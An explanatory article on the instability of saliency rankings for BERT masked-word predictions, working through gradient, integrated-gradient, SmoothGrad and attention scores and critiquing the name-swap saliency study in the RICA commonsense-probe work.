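# Instability of word-importance explanations of masked word predictions when names change

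## What does a saliency tool report about a masked word prediction?

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known one. Given a sentence with a blank, the model returns a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A saliency tool gives each word in the sentence a score for its importance to one such prediction, and usually displays the scores as coloured highlights. Researchers read the highlights as evidence about which clues the model relies on.

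A saliency tool can highlight different words even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Can BERT Reason?*, ran one on BERT and found that the top words changed when they re-entered the same sentence and when they renamed the people in it. They therefore kept only words that ranked in the top five in at least three of five trials.

BERT is old, but similar models are still heavily used. Chat assistants run on decoders, which predict the next token from the text to its left. Masked models are encoders, which read in both directions, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends them where the output is a label, a span of text or a search score. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, list document retrieval for chat systems, quality filtering of the text on which larger models train, and reward modelling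 (scoring a model's outputs during reinforcement learning). *ModernELECTRA* (2026) adds named-entity recognition and the re-ranking of search results, and counts ModernBERT and mmBERT, both from 2025, among the current masked models. *NeoMME* (2026) supports the preference for encoders by citing a fairly clean comparison, Ettin, which trained encoders and decoders with matched shapes, data order and recipes. The encoders did better on classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better on generation. For a job such as classification, engineers usually add a small classification layer to the trained model and train it further, so users rarely see a masked prediction. These models learn by filling blanks, however, and this remains an easy way to test what they have learned.

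### From a sentence to a loss

Take this sentence:

> Alice is Bob's lawyer, so Alice is [MASK] ignorant of the law than Bob.

The statement comes from a set curated by hand by Zhou and colleagues, who wrote it with the letters A and B instead of the names Alice and Bob. The missing word is "less".

BERT reads text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) puts BERT's vocabulary at about 30,000 tokens, and BERT splits any word outside that list into several pieces. If every word in the lawyer sentence has its own entry, the sentence has 18 tokens, or 20 with the markers BERT adds at the start and end. Alice and Bob each appear twice and take up one position each time, but a rare name could take up several.

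The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the input. In the smaller standard version, BERT-base, the list has 768 numbers. The model adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Below, $x_i$ is the embedding at position $i$. Twelve layers then update all 20 lists, and in each layer every position can use information from every other.

At the masked position the last layer produces a vector $h$. In outline, following the description in *Language models and Automated Essay Scoring* (2019), the model multiplies $h$ by the embedding $e_v$ of each vocabulary entry $v$ and adds a constant for that entry, which gives a raw score:

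$$z_v = e_v \cdot h + b_v$$

A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities, all positive and with a sum of 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Now pick one word $y$, the target word. The loss for that word is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$L = -\log p(y)$$

The loss is about 0.11 when the target has probability 0.9, 0.69 when it has probability 0.5, and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. In training, the target is the original word in the text. *BERT* (2018) describes a training procedure that selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with the mask, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the selected tokens. A gradient-based saliency tool uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to changes in the input.

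### Four ways to score the tokens

"Importance" can refer to several quantities that are not interchangeable. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), the open-source toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used, offers a plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Attention weights are a common alternative that needs no gradient.

**The gradient norm.** The gradient of the loss with respect to one embedding is itself a list of 768 numbers, one for each number in the embedding. The score is the length of that list, taken as a vector:

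$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}, \qquad s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2$$

If the embedding at position $i$ moves by a small vector $\delta$, the loss changes by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. Among all moves of the same length, the largest such change is that length times $s_i$. So the norm $s_i$ measures the steepest rate at which the loss can change when only this token's embedding moves.

This is narrower than importance in the everyday sense. A slightly shifted embedding of "lawyer" is not the embedding of any other word, so the calculation describes a sentence nobody could type. The norm also discards the sign, so a word that pushes against the prediction can score as high as one that supports it. A common variant keeps the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) multiplies the gradient by the embedding, $-g_i \cdot x_i$,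 and then rescales the results across the sentence.

Working the gradient through the softmax shows a little more:

$$g_i = \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i}$$

The second term is the effect on the target word's raw score, and the sum is the average effect on every word's raw score, weighted by probability. A token therefore gets a high saliency score when a small change to its embedding shifts the target's raw score relative to those of other likely words. When the model gives the target almost all the probability, the two terms nearly cancel and all the gradients shrink together. This means raw gradient norms are not comparable between confident and doubtful predictions, which is a good reason to normalise them within each sentence.

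**Integrated gradients.** A word can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the whole output of 1 is due to $x$. Their remedy is to start from a baseline input $x'$ that carries no information, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and add up the gradients along the way:

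$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, such as the probability of the target word, and the formula applies to each of the 768 numbers separately. In the toy case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and they found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

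The method measures each token's share of the difference between the output on this sentence and the output on the baseline. The baseline is a choice, and choosing one for text is awkward. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. They concede that an all-zero input corresponds to no valid text.

The toolkit's version of integrated gradients also differs from the original. Wallace and colleagues integrate the gradient of the loss, while Sundararajan and colleagues integrate the gradient of the output. For a plain gradient, this choice does not affect the ranking, because the gradient of $-\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $-p$, and $p$ is the same for every token. Along a path, $p$ changes at each step, so the two versions weight the steps differently and can rank the tokens differently. Wallace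 and colleagues then reduce each token's 768 numbers to their norm, as they do for all three methods. These norms do not add up to the difference in output, so the scores lack the completeness of the original method.

**SmoothGrad.** Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, worked on images and started from a different complaint, that gradient maps look noisy. They moved a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. The network still classified it correctly at every point on the way, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their conclusion was that the gradient at one exact point means less than a local average, so they add random noise to the input $n$ times and average:

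$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x + \varepsilon_k}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

(The original uses the score of an image class in place of $L$.) For images, the maps that looked best by eye came from noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. For language models, Wallace and colleagues add small Gaussian noise to every embedding and average the gradients.

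The average measures the typical sensitivity of the loss in a small neighbourhood of the sentence. It does little to solve the plateau problem. In the toy function at $x = 2$, the slope is five standard deviations away for noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average stays practically zero. Because the noise is random, a second run averages over different copies of the sentence.

**Attention weights.** A transformer layer moves information between positions through attention heads. In each head the masked position $m$ has a query vector $q_m$, every position $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, and the weight is another softmax:

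$$a_{m,i} = \frac{\exp(q_m \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_m \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors, 64 in BERT-base. The weight is the share with which the masked position draws on position $i$ in that head. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so every token has 144 such weights, and whoever wants one number per token must choose a head or average over them.

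This formula does not include the target word. The weights for a given sentence are the same whether one wants to explain "less" or "more", so attention cannot show why the model gave one a higher probability than the other. Attention is also only one of the ways a word can influence the output. In an older kind of network studied by Sundararajan and colleagues, a word can also act through memory cells, and they called a picture drawn from attention alone incomplete. Transformers have a version of this problem. After the first layer, the position where "lawyer" stood already holds a mixture of "lawyer" and its neighbours, so a large weight on that position in layer nine is a weight on the whole mixture.

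Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, report that saliency methods often disagree about the same prediction of the same model. Some of this disagreement is error, and some arises because the methods measure different quantities.

### Which word do the scores explain?

The three gradient-based methods need a target word. Wallace and colleagues use the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, because they want to explain why the model made that prediction. Their toolkit first runs the model, then takes the word with the highest probability and computes the loss as if that word were correct.

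Their published example is the sentence "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient." BERT's top words for the blank were:

| Word | Probability |
|---|---|
| nurse | 47.1% |
| woman | 16.4% |
| doctor | 10.0% |
| mother | 3.4% |
| girl | 3.0% |

So "nurse" becomes the target, with a loss of about 0.75. The toolkit computes the plain gradient at each token and highlights the tokens with the largest norms. Wallace and colleagues conclude from the highlights that BERT uses the pronoun "her" and the hospital word "emergency" to predict "nurse".

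The scores measure only how sensitive the loss for "nurse" is to the embedding of "her". BERT may well have absorbed a stereotype, but the scores don't establish that. They don't indicate whether "her" makes "nurse" more or less likely, or which competing words matter. "Her" plausibly raises "nurse" relative to "doctor", but it must also help "woman", "mother" and "girl", which compete with "nurse" for the same probability, and a single norm combines all these effects. The obvious check is to replace "her" with "his" and compare the probabilities, but Wallace and colleagues do not report doing this.

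In the lawyer sentence the correct word is "less", but the tool explains "less" only if BERT ranks it first out of its whole vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred "more" to "less" in 94% of statements, although each word was correct equally often. If BERT does the same here, the tool highlights the words that mattered to a wrong answer, and a reader who assumes the answer was right will think those words helped BERT reach "less". A third word could also rank first, and the tool would then explain that one. The test scores would not show this, because Zhou and colleagues checked only whether the correct word ranked above its opposite. The top word could also change when the names change, and comparing the two sets of scores would then make little sense because they would be about different words.

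### From scores to a top-five set

AllenNLP's documentation describes the output as normalised values, one for each input token. Sorting the tokens by these values gives a ranking. The top-five set is the five highest-scoring tokens, regardless of their order. For the lawyer sentence, that is a quarter of its 20 tokens, and the set can include the mask, the punctuation and the markers at either end unless someone filters them out first.

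Here is what that does to close scores. The numbers are invented, with each column normalised so that the scores sum to 1.

| Token | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| than | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.300 |
| ignorant | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.099 |
| lawyer | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| so | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| law | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| Bob (at the end) | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| the other 14 tokens together | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.354 |

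Between run A and run B, no listed score moves by more than 0.002, yet "Bob" replaces "law" in the top-five set. Anyone who saw only the sets would say that the model relied on a legal term in one run and on a name in the other. Between A and C, the share of "than" doubles, but the top-five set stays the same. The set changes only when a word crosses the border between fifth and sixth place. How often that happens depends as much on how close the scores near the border are as on how much the scores move. If a sentence has one dominant word and a long tail of near-ties, its top five will change often, however good the method is.

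Normalised scores are hard to compare across runs. In run C, the shares of "ignorant" and "lawyer" can fall even if their raw scores don't change, because a rise in the raw score of "than" alone lowers every other token's share. Normalising keeps the ranking within a run, since it divides all scores by the same total. The raw scores would show whether a token's own score changed or only the total did, but a published list of top words includes neither the raw scores nor the gaps between them.

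Using enough runs and the full scores can fix these problems, but the explanation can still be wrong about the model. Stability is how little an explanation changes across runs, or across changes to the sentence that should not matter. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the prediction depended on. A tool that always highlighted the first five tokens would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about BERT.

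## What happened when the same sentence was explained with five different names?

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied whether language models can draw everyday inferences, and the saliency runs were a side study. They released the work as a preprint, *Can BERT Reason?*, in May 2020 and published a much larger version in 2021 called *RICA*, for "Robust Inference capability based on Commonsense Axioms". The evidence that the explanations were unstable is one sentence in an appendix of *RICA*.

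### Probes about prindags and flubergs

Each probe tests a rule that people take for granted, for example that lighter things float better. Zhou and colleagues wrote the probes about things that don't exist, so that a model could not answer from memory. One probe states that a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the model must use that to fill the blank in "a prindag should float [MASK] than a fluberg". The invented words are random strings of 3 to 12 characters, chosen because they do not occur in the models' training text.

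Most rules come in 24 wordings. Rephrasing the second half with negations, antonyms and paraphrases gives eight, and each of those has three versions, one with the two entities in their original places and two with them swapped in one half of the sentence. In one wording, A is wider than B and therefore "finds it harder to slip through cracks". In another, B is wider, so A "does not find it harder". In a third, A is wider again and "finds it easier to be blocked by cracks". Because the right word switches between "harder" and "easier", a model has to follow the logic to get it right each time.

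Zhou and colleagues score a masked model by comparing the probabilities it gives to two words, the right one and its opposite. The model is correct if the right word is more probable, even if it ranks many other words above both. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. In *RICA* they tested two sizes of BERT, two sizes of RoBERTa (a masked model with the same architecture as BERT) and GPT-2. Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, they compared the probabilities of whole sentences for it instead. Without extra training, all five models scored around 50%. Twenty people answered a 5% sample of the test, and their majority answers were 91.7% accurate. Extra training lifted the RoBERTa models above 80% on statements generated in the same way as the training examples, but every model stayed near 50% on the more varied statements that human editors had put together.

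Much of this is due to the models' preference for "more" over "less", which extends to other positive words such as "easier". Using Google's Ngram Viewer, Zhou and colleagues found that the positive words are about five times as common as the negative ones. The probes use both kinds equally often, so a model that always picks the positive word gets half of the probes right without any reasoning.

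The preprint includes explanations of BERT's predictions but doesn't report BERT's accuracy. The *RICA* scores suggest that BERT ranked the wrong word above the right one in about half of the sentences whose predictions the tool explained.

### Common names in place of invented ones

BERT splits an invented string such as "fluberg" into pieces, which might hurt its performance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by putting common names into the probes about social situations, where the entities are people. Accuracy did not change significantly, and they concluded that the invented strings neither help nor hinder the models. This was a weak test, because a model that answers "more" almost regardless of the sentence scores about 50% with any names. Accuracy could therefore stay the same even if the names affected the model in other ways.

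It is unclear how many of these real-name probes the saliency study uses. The preprint gives 480, while *RICA* gives 4,800 for the name test and describes the saliency set as the same one. Social probes make up 30% of the 1,600 hand-curated statements in *RICA*, which is 480, and ten choices of names for each would make 4,800. But *RICA* also mentions that each statement was repeated three times, which would give 1,440. The saliency results probably rest on 480 distinct sentences, because five trials on each would take 2,400 runs of the tool, while five trials on each of 4,800 would take 24,000, a great many for a demonstration website.

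### Five trials and a vote

Zhou and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on BERT through the public demo of AllenNLP Interpret. They do not say which size of BERT the demo used. For each probe, they ran the tool five times, with a new pair of names each time, and noted the five words with the highest scores in each trial. They kept the words that made the top five in at least three trials.

The invented results below illustrate what could happen when five different names are used in the lawyer sentence, "Alice is Bob's lawyer, so Alice is [MASK] ignorant of the law than Bob".

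| Trial | Names | Top-five set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Bob | than, ignorant, lawyer, so, Bob |
| 2 | Mary, Tom | than, ignorant, law, Tom, is |
| 3 | Emma, Paul | than, lawyer, so, ignorant, Emma |
| 4 | Jane, Mark | than, law, ignorant, Mark, the |
| 5 | Ruth, Sam | than, lawyer, so, Ruth, Sam |

"Than" gets five votes, "ignorant" four, and "lawyer" and "so" three each, so these four words are kept. "Law" gets two and is dropped. At least one name makes the top five in every trial, but no name can be kept, because each occurs in only one trial. A researcher could avoid this by counting names by role, with Bob, Tom and Mark all counted as "the client". Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they did this, or whether they left out punctuation and the special markers before picking the top five.

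### Which words survived

Zhou and colleagues introduced the vote because they found the explanations "not very consistent", both when they repeated the same sentence and when they used new names.

Across all the probes, the three words ranked as most important were "than", "not" and "so". Zhou and colleagues found this sensible, since the words signal comparison, negation and cause. "Not" and "so" also correspond to logical connectives they had used to build the probes. An average of 3.4 words remained per probe, of which 1.5 were specific to the knowledge being tested, such as "lawyer". Zhou and colleagues concluded that BERT recognises the relevant words but cannot infer the right answer from them.

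The overall top three is less informative than it looks because some words appear in far more probes than others. "So" occurs in practically every probe and "than" in most of them, while "lawyer" occurs only in the wordings of a single statement, of which there are at most 24. Zhou and colleagues say only that they aggregated the results across all probes. If this means that they counted how often each word survived, "lawyer" could score at most 24 out of 480, and the common words of the templates would come out on top almost automatically. A fairer count would divide each word's survivals by the number of probes that contain it. Finding out whether BERT really used the word would still take other tests.

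The reported 44% (1.5 out of 3.4) also needs a baseline. The lawyer sentence has nine words besides the names and the mask. Three of them ("lawyer", "ignorant" and "law") clearly belong to the knowledge tested, or five if the whole phrase "ignorant of the law" counts. Picking words at random would therefore yield 33% or 56% knowledge words, and the reported 44% lies in between. One sentence can't establish the baseline for the whole set, but without a baseline the figure does not show that BERT singles out the relevant words.

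The average of 3.4 also can't serve as a measure of stability, because names in the top five can lower it even when the rankings are steady. If all five trials gave the same five words, all five would survive. But if a name takes one of the five places in every trial, and names are not counted by role, only four words survive even when the trials agree on everything else. With two names, only three survive. The same average could therefore come from fairly steady rankings with names near the top, or from unsteady rankings without them.

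### Why the steady answers are not a fair comparison

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the answers depend on the entities. In the preprint, they report filling each of 1,440 probes with ten different pairs of invented words. The answer was the same all ten times for 1,343 of the probes, or 93%. Since the explanations did shift, new names seem to disrupt only the saliency tool and not the prediction.

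The two results aren't comparable enough to show that. One comes from invented strings and the other from common names, which appear often in BERT's training text and may have many associations for the model. The models may also differ. The explanations are of BERT, but the preprint does not specify which model gave the 1,343 steady answers, and BERT is not among the models it scores.

The "answer" is probably also a different thing from the prediction that the tool explains. It appears to be the choice between the two opposites, whereas the demo explains the most probable word in the whole vocabulary. Suppose that with one pair of names BERT gives "more" a probability of 0.30 and "less" 0.02, and with another pair 0.10 and 0.08. The answer is "more" both times. Yet "more" has lost two thirds of its probability and may no longer be the word that the tool explains. Zhou and colleagues also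 defined a finer measure that would register such a shift. Their confidence ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

and in this example, where "less" is right, it moves from −0.88 to −0.11 while the answer stays the same.

The bias towards positive words further weakens the 93% as evidence that the model treats all names alike. A model that always picked the positive word would give the same answer under all ten pairs on every probe, so we should expect steady answers from a bias as heavy as the one Zhou and colleagues describe. A top-five set changes much more easily because it has near-ties around fifth place.

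### Two causes in every trial

Zhou and colleagues also give no figure for the explanations that can be compared with the 93%. They do not report how many of the top five words two trials typically shared, or in what share of probes the set changed at all. "Not very consistent" could mean that one of the five words occasionally changed, or that most of the list was new each time.

The amount of noise and the number of noisy copies are also missing. According to AllenNLP's *smooth_gradient* documentation, users pass only the model wrapper to the method, so they can't choose either setting. Zhou and colleagues therefore presumably got whatever values were in the demo's code at the time.

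The most serious gap is in the design. Each trial used new names and was also a new run of a tool that adds random noise. Write the score of the word "law" in trial $t$ as

$$s_t = m + n_t + r_t$$

where $m$ is its average score, $n_t$ is the name effect (the shift caused by that trial's names) and $r_t$ is the run noise, which would be there even if the names stayed the same. With one run per choice of names, only the sum of $n_t$ and $r_t$ is visible. In the invented table, "law" makes the top five in trials 2 and 4. Perhaps BERT treats Mary and Tom differently from Alice and Bob. Or "law" may simply sit close to fifth place, and the noise happened to lift it over the line twice. The table fits both accounts equally well, and so would a real table from these five trials.

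Entering the same sentence again isolates the run noise. Zhou and colleagues did this before they settled on the vote, and the top words changed, so the run noise was large enough to matter. If the ranking can change while the names stay the same, it will also change in some trials with new names, even if BERT treats every name identically. Their other observation, that the ranking changed when the names did, is therefore not enough to establish a name effect. The ranking would have to change more, or more often, with new names than it does between repeated runs with the same names. Measuring that takes several runs for each choice of names, and the five-trial design has only one.

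Zhou and colleagues wanted a list of words that did not depend on a single run or pair of names, so it was reasonable to vary both at once. But because both varied, the five trials are poor evidence of how BERT responds to names.

### Repeating the study today

Readers can't count on the original website to fill these gaps. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has stopped work on its AllenNLP toolkit, according to its *AllenNLP Library* page. The developers promised to answer questions and fix bugs only until 16 December 2022. According to a notice on a mirrored copy of the AllenNLP demo's code, nobody maintains the demo any longer, and the owner archived the code on 20 January 2023. Whether AI2's servers still respond to the demo is unclear.

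Running the code locally partly gets around this. The instructions for the AllenNLP demo include a command that opens it on the user's own computer, but by default this starts only the web interface and forwards every request to AI2's servers, so it returns no results if those servers are down. The user can avoid this by also building the server for a particular model locally, if the old software still installs. The AllenNLP library is still available for download.

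For a new study, it would be easier to reimplement SmoothGrad, since the method only needs gradients from noisy copies of the input. A researcher could then set the noise, fix the random seed and save the full scores for every run, including repeated runs with the same names. The new code would not reproduce the exact rankings from 2020, because those depended on random draws.

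## Why can the same sentence get a different ranking on a second run?

SmoothGrad draws new random noise on every run, so the scores for the lawyer sentence differ slightly between runs even though BERT's prediction is the same. If two words have close scores, a slight difference is enough to swap their ranks.

Smilkov and colleagues point out that computing the exact average over an input's neighbourhood is intractable when the input has many dimensions. The lawyer sentence has 20 × 768 = 15,360 dimensions. A SmoothGrad score is therefore an estimate from a random sample, like an opinion poll result.

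### How often two words swap places

Call a word's average score over all possible noisy copies its true score, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores from single copies. If a run averages $n$ independent copies, the standard error of the result is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two words have true scores of 0.21 and 0.19, the standard deviation per copy is 0.05 for both, and their errors are independent. With 10 copies, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

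$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.022$$

The standard error of the difference, 0.0224, is slightly more than the true gap of 0.02. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the less important word ranks higher with probability $\Phi(-0.02/0.0224) \approx 0.19$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. So about 19% of runs put the words in the wrong order, and two runs disagree roughly 30% of the time. With 100 copies, the standard error falls to 0.007, and only about 0.2% of runs get the order wrong.

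The difference in importance between the words affects their ranking even more than the number of copies does. The table shows the share of runs that put the words in the wrong order for the original difference and for a difference one-tenth as large.

| Noisy copies | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 47% |
| 10 | 19% | 46% |
| 50 | 2% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 19% |

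Keeping wrong orderings to at most 5% of runs takes 34 copies for the larger gap and about 3,400 for the smaller one. A gap one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many copies.

The assumption of independent errors is probably wrong, because both scores come from the same noisy copies. When a copy lowers the model's probability for the target word, the gradients of all tokens tend to grow together, which raises both scores without changing their order. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, 10 copies would give the wrong order in about 10% of runs instead of 19%. The errors could also be negatively correlated, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise the figure to 23%.

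### Near ties at fifth place

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often near ties change the top-five set. Suppose four words always make the top five and the next four are practically tied and equally noisy. Each of the tied words takes fifth place in a quarter of the runs, so two runs produce the same top-five set 25% of the time. If three words always make the top five and six are tied for the other two places, there are 15 possible pairs, so two runs agree about 7% of the time.

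Small errors in the scores could therefore explain the changes that Zhou and colleagues saw when they re-entered a sentence. Using more copies stabilizes the ranking only once the standard error is well below the gaps between the words' scores, and it can't resolve an exact tie.

### Averaging gradients or averaging their lengths

The calculation above treats a word's score as the average of its scores on single copies. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) computes SmoothGrad this way: it takes the norm of a token's gradient for each noisy copy, then averages the norms. Wallace and colleagues, according to their article, average the gradients first and then take the norm.

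Averaging a token's gradients before taking the norm can give a very different score from taking the norms first and averaging those. If the gradients in half of the copies are the opposite of those in the other half, they average to zero, though their average norm may be large. The average norm measures how steep the loss typically is in any direction, while the average gradient captures only the slope that is consistent across copies.

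Averaging the gradients first also makes the scores too high when there are few copies. Write $g$ for the average gradient over all possible copies, $\hat g$ for the estimate from $n$ copies, and $V$ for the sum of the variances of the gradient's 768 numbers. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{n}$$

The extra term is never negative, and it is largest for the tokens with the noisiest gradients. In a made-up example, token A has a true norm of 3 and $V = 60$, and token B has a true norm of 4 and $V = 5$. With 5 copies, A scores about 4.6 and B about 4.1. With 100 copies, A scores about 3.1 and B about 4.0. If the variance is about equal across the 768 numbers, A ranks above B in nearly every run with 5 copies. Repeating the run would then make the ranking look reliable, even though the order is wrong.

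### The noise level changes what the score measures

Adding copies brings the score closer to a limit. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise level determines that limit. Two people who use different noise levels can get different rankings even if both average over a million copies.

The toy function of Sundararajan and colleagues, which rises with slope 1 up to $x = 1$ and is flat from there on, makes this easy to see. At $x = 1.2$ the plain gradient is 0. The smoothed gradient equals the share of noisy copies that land below 1, which depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise:

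| $\sigma$ | Smoothed gradient at $x = 1.2$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 |

Another input with a constant slope of 0.1 would rank above the toy input at $\sigma = 0.1$ and below it at $\sigma = 0.2$. Both rankings are exact, so using more copies would not make them agree.

More noise can help with plateaus like this one. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses SmoothGrad partly for this purpose, but it works only if the noise is large enough to move some copies past the plateau's edge. More noise also makes the copies less like the original input. For images, *AdaptGrad* traces part of the noise in SmoothGrad's maps to copies with values outside the valid range, and puts the share of this "inherent noise" at up to 12.62%. Averaging over more copies doesn't remove it. Embeddings have no such range, so the figure doesn't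 apply to language models.

A noise setting that looks small can also change an embedding a lot. If the 768 numbers in an embedding are typically around 0.05 in size, the embedding has a length of about 1.4. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ then adds a random vector a fifth as long as the embedding. The random vector is twice as long as the embedding with $\sigma = 0.1$ and twenty times as long with $\sigma = 1$.

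### Which settings people use

The usual advice of about 50 copies and 10% to 20% noise comes from experiments on images. Smilkov and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet photographs and a small network for MNIST handwritten digits. They had no ground truth for the maps, so they judged them by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images. They also noted that the best noise level depends on the input.

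A visual comparison of maps made with 50 and 100 copies doesn't measure how well two runs agree. Individual pixels may change without a viewer noticing, because the viewer sees the overall shape. A top-five list has no overall shape, so its reader depends on the order of a few individual scores.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured this for images in *SAM*, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Two were ordinary, and two had extra training to resist small pixel changes. At a constant noise level, they compared SmoothGrad maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800. The maps were almost identical for the resistant classifiers but noticeably less consistent for the ordinary ones, even where they looked stable by eye. In one comparison, the pixel values at 50 and 800 copies differed over five times as much for the ordinary classifier as for its resistant counterpart.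 Enough copies for one model can therefore be too few for another, and a figure from image classifiers is a poor guide to BERT. The maps also changed a lot with the noise level.

Another reason to use fewer copies is to save computation, since each copy requires its own gradient. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) used only 10 for this reason and acknowledged that this makes the output noisier. A noise level chosen for one dataset also transfers poorly to others. In the same paper, the best level for MNIST was 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images, whereas the level chosen for the small colour photographs of CIFAR10 was equal to their standard deviation.

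Some software defaults are well below 50 copies. Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, which applies SmoothGrad to PyTorch models, averages 5 copies by default. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, averages 10 by default but 50 in its usage example. Xplique, which works with Keras models, defaults to 50. The last column of the table applies each number of copies to the invented pair of words with scores of 0.21 and 0.19.

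| Software | Noisy copies | Noise setting | Runs with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, default | 5 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Interpreto, default | 10 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Interpreto, usage example | 50 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Xplique, default | 50 | 0.2 | 2% |

These percentages are calculated with a fixed standard deviation per copy of 0.05, but it would actually change with the noise setting. Captum's setting of 1.0 is an absolute standard deviation, not scaled to the input. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, this is 100% noise by Smilkov and colleagues' measure, and for the embedding described above, it would obscure the word. Anyone applying Captum to a language model should set the noise according to the size of the embeddings.

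The table omits the settings behind the 2020 rankings because neither Wallace and colleagues nor the AllenNLP documentation gives them. The documentation also doesn't confirm that the code takes the norm of the averaged gradient, as the article describes. To work out how much those rankings vary between runs, we would need the source code of the version the demo ran and the unpublished spread of the scores across copies.

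### Which other methods give the same answer twice

Plain gradients and attention weights involve no random draws, so the same model and sentence should give the same scores every time. Integrated gradients also gives repeatable scores if the baseline and the steps along the path are fixed. Using too few steps causes an error, but the error is identical in every run, so repeating the run can't reveal it.

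Dropout can make even these methods vary. This training technique randomly sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero at each pass, and engineers normally switch it off when they use the trained model. If they forget, the prediction also changes from run to run, so comparing predictions from two runs is a quick way to spot the mistake.

Floating-point rounding causes much smaller differences. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums across many units and don't always combine the parts in the same order. In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 17 million, so it should matter only for words that are practically tied. In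 bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the change can be as large as one part in 256. Accumulated over many layers, such errors could plausibly swap two words whose scores are 1% or 2% apart.

Like SmoothGrad, LIME varies between runs because it uses random samples. For text, it deletes random sets of words, records the model's output for each shortened sentence, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The linear model's weights become the scores. A new run deletes different sets of words and so gets different weights. Bansal and colleagues tested the image version, which masks random patches of a photograph, and found that changing only the random seed often changed the importance maps.

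Shapley values, which come from game theory, have an exact definition. A word's value is the average change in the output when it is added to the words before it, over all possible orders of the words. The lawyer sentence has 17 tokens besides the mask and the two special markers, so an exact calculation needs the model's output for 131,072 combinations of present and absent tokens, and each additional token doubles that number. Most tools therefore sample the orders at random, and their errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as in SmoothGrad.

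### What a fixed random seed does

A computer generates "random" noise from a starting number, the seed. With the same seed, software and hardware, SmoothGrad normally draws the same noise and returns the same ranking, which helps when checking someone else's result or finding a bug. Captum's noise function has no setting for the seed, so users must set it for all of PyTorch. A comment in Captum's source code warns that making the noise repeatable looks very difficult.

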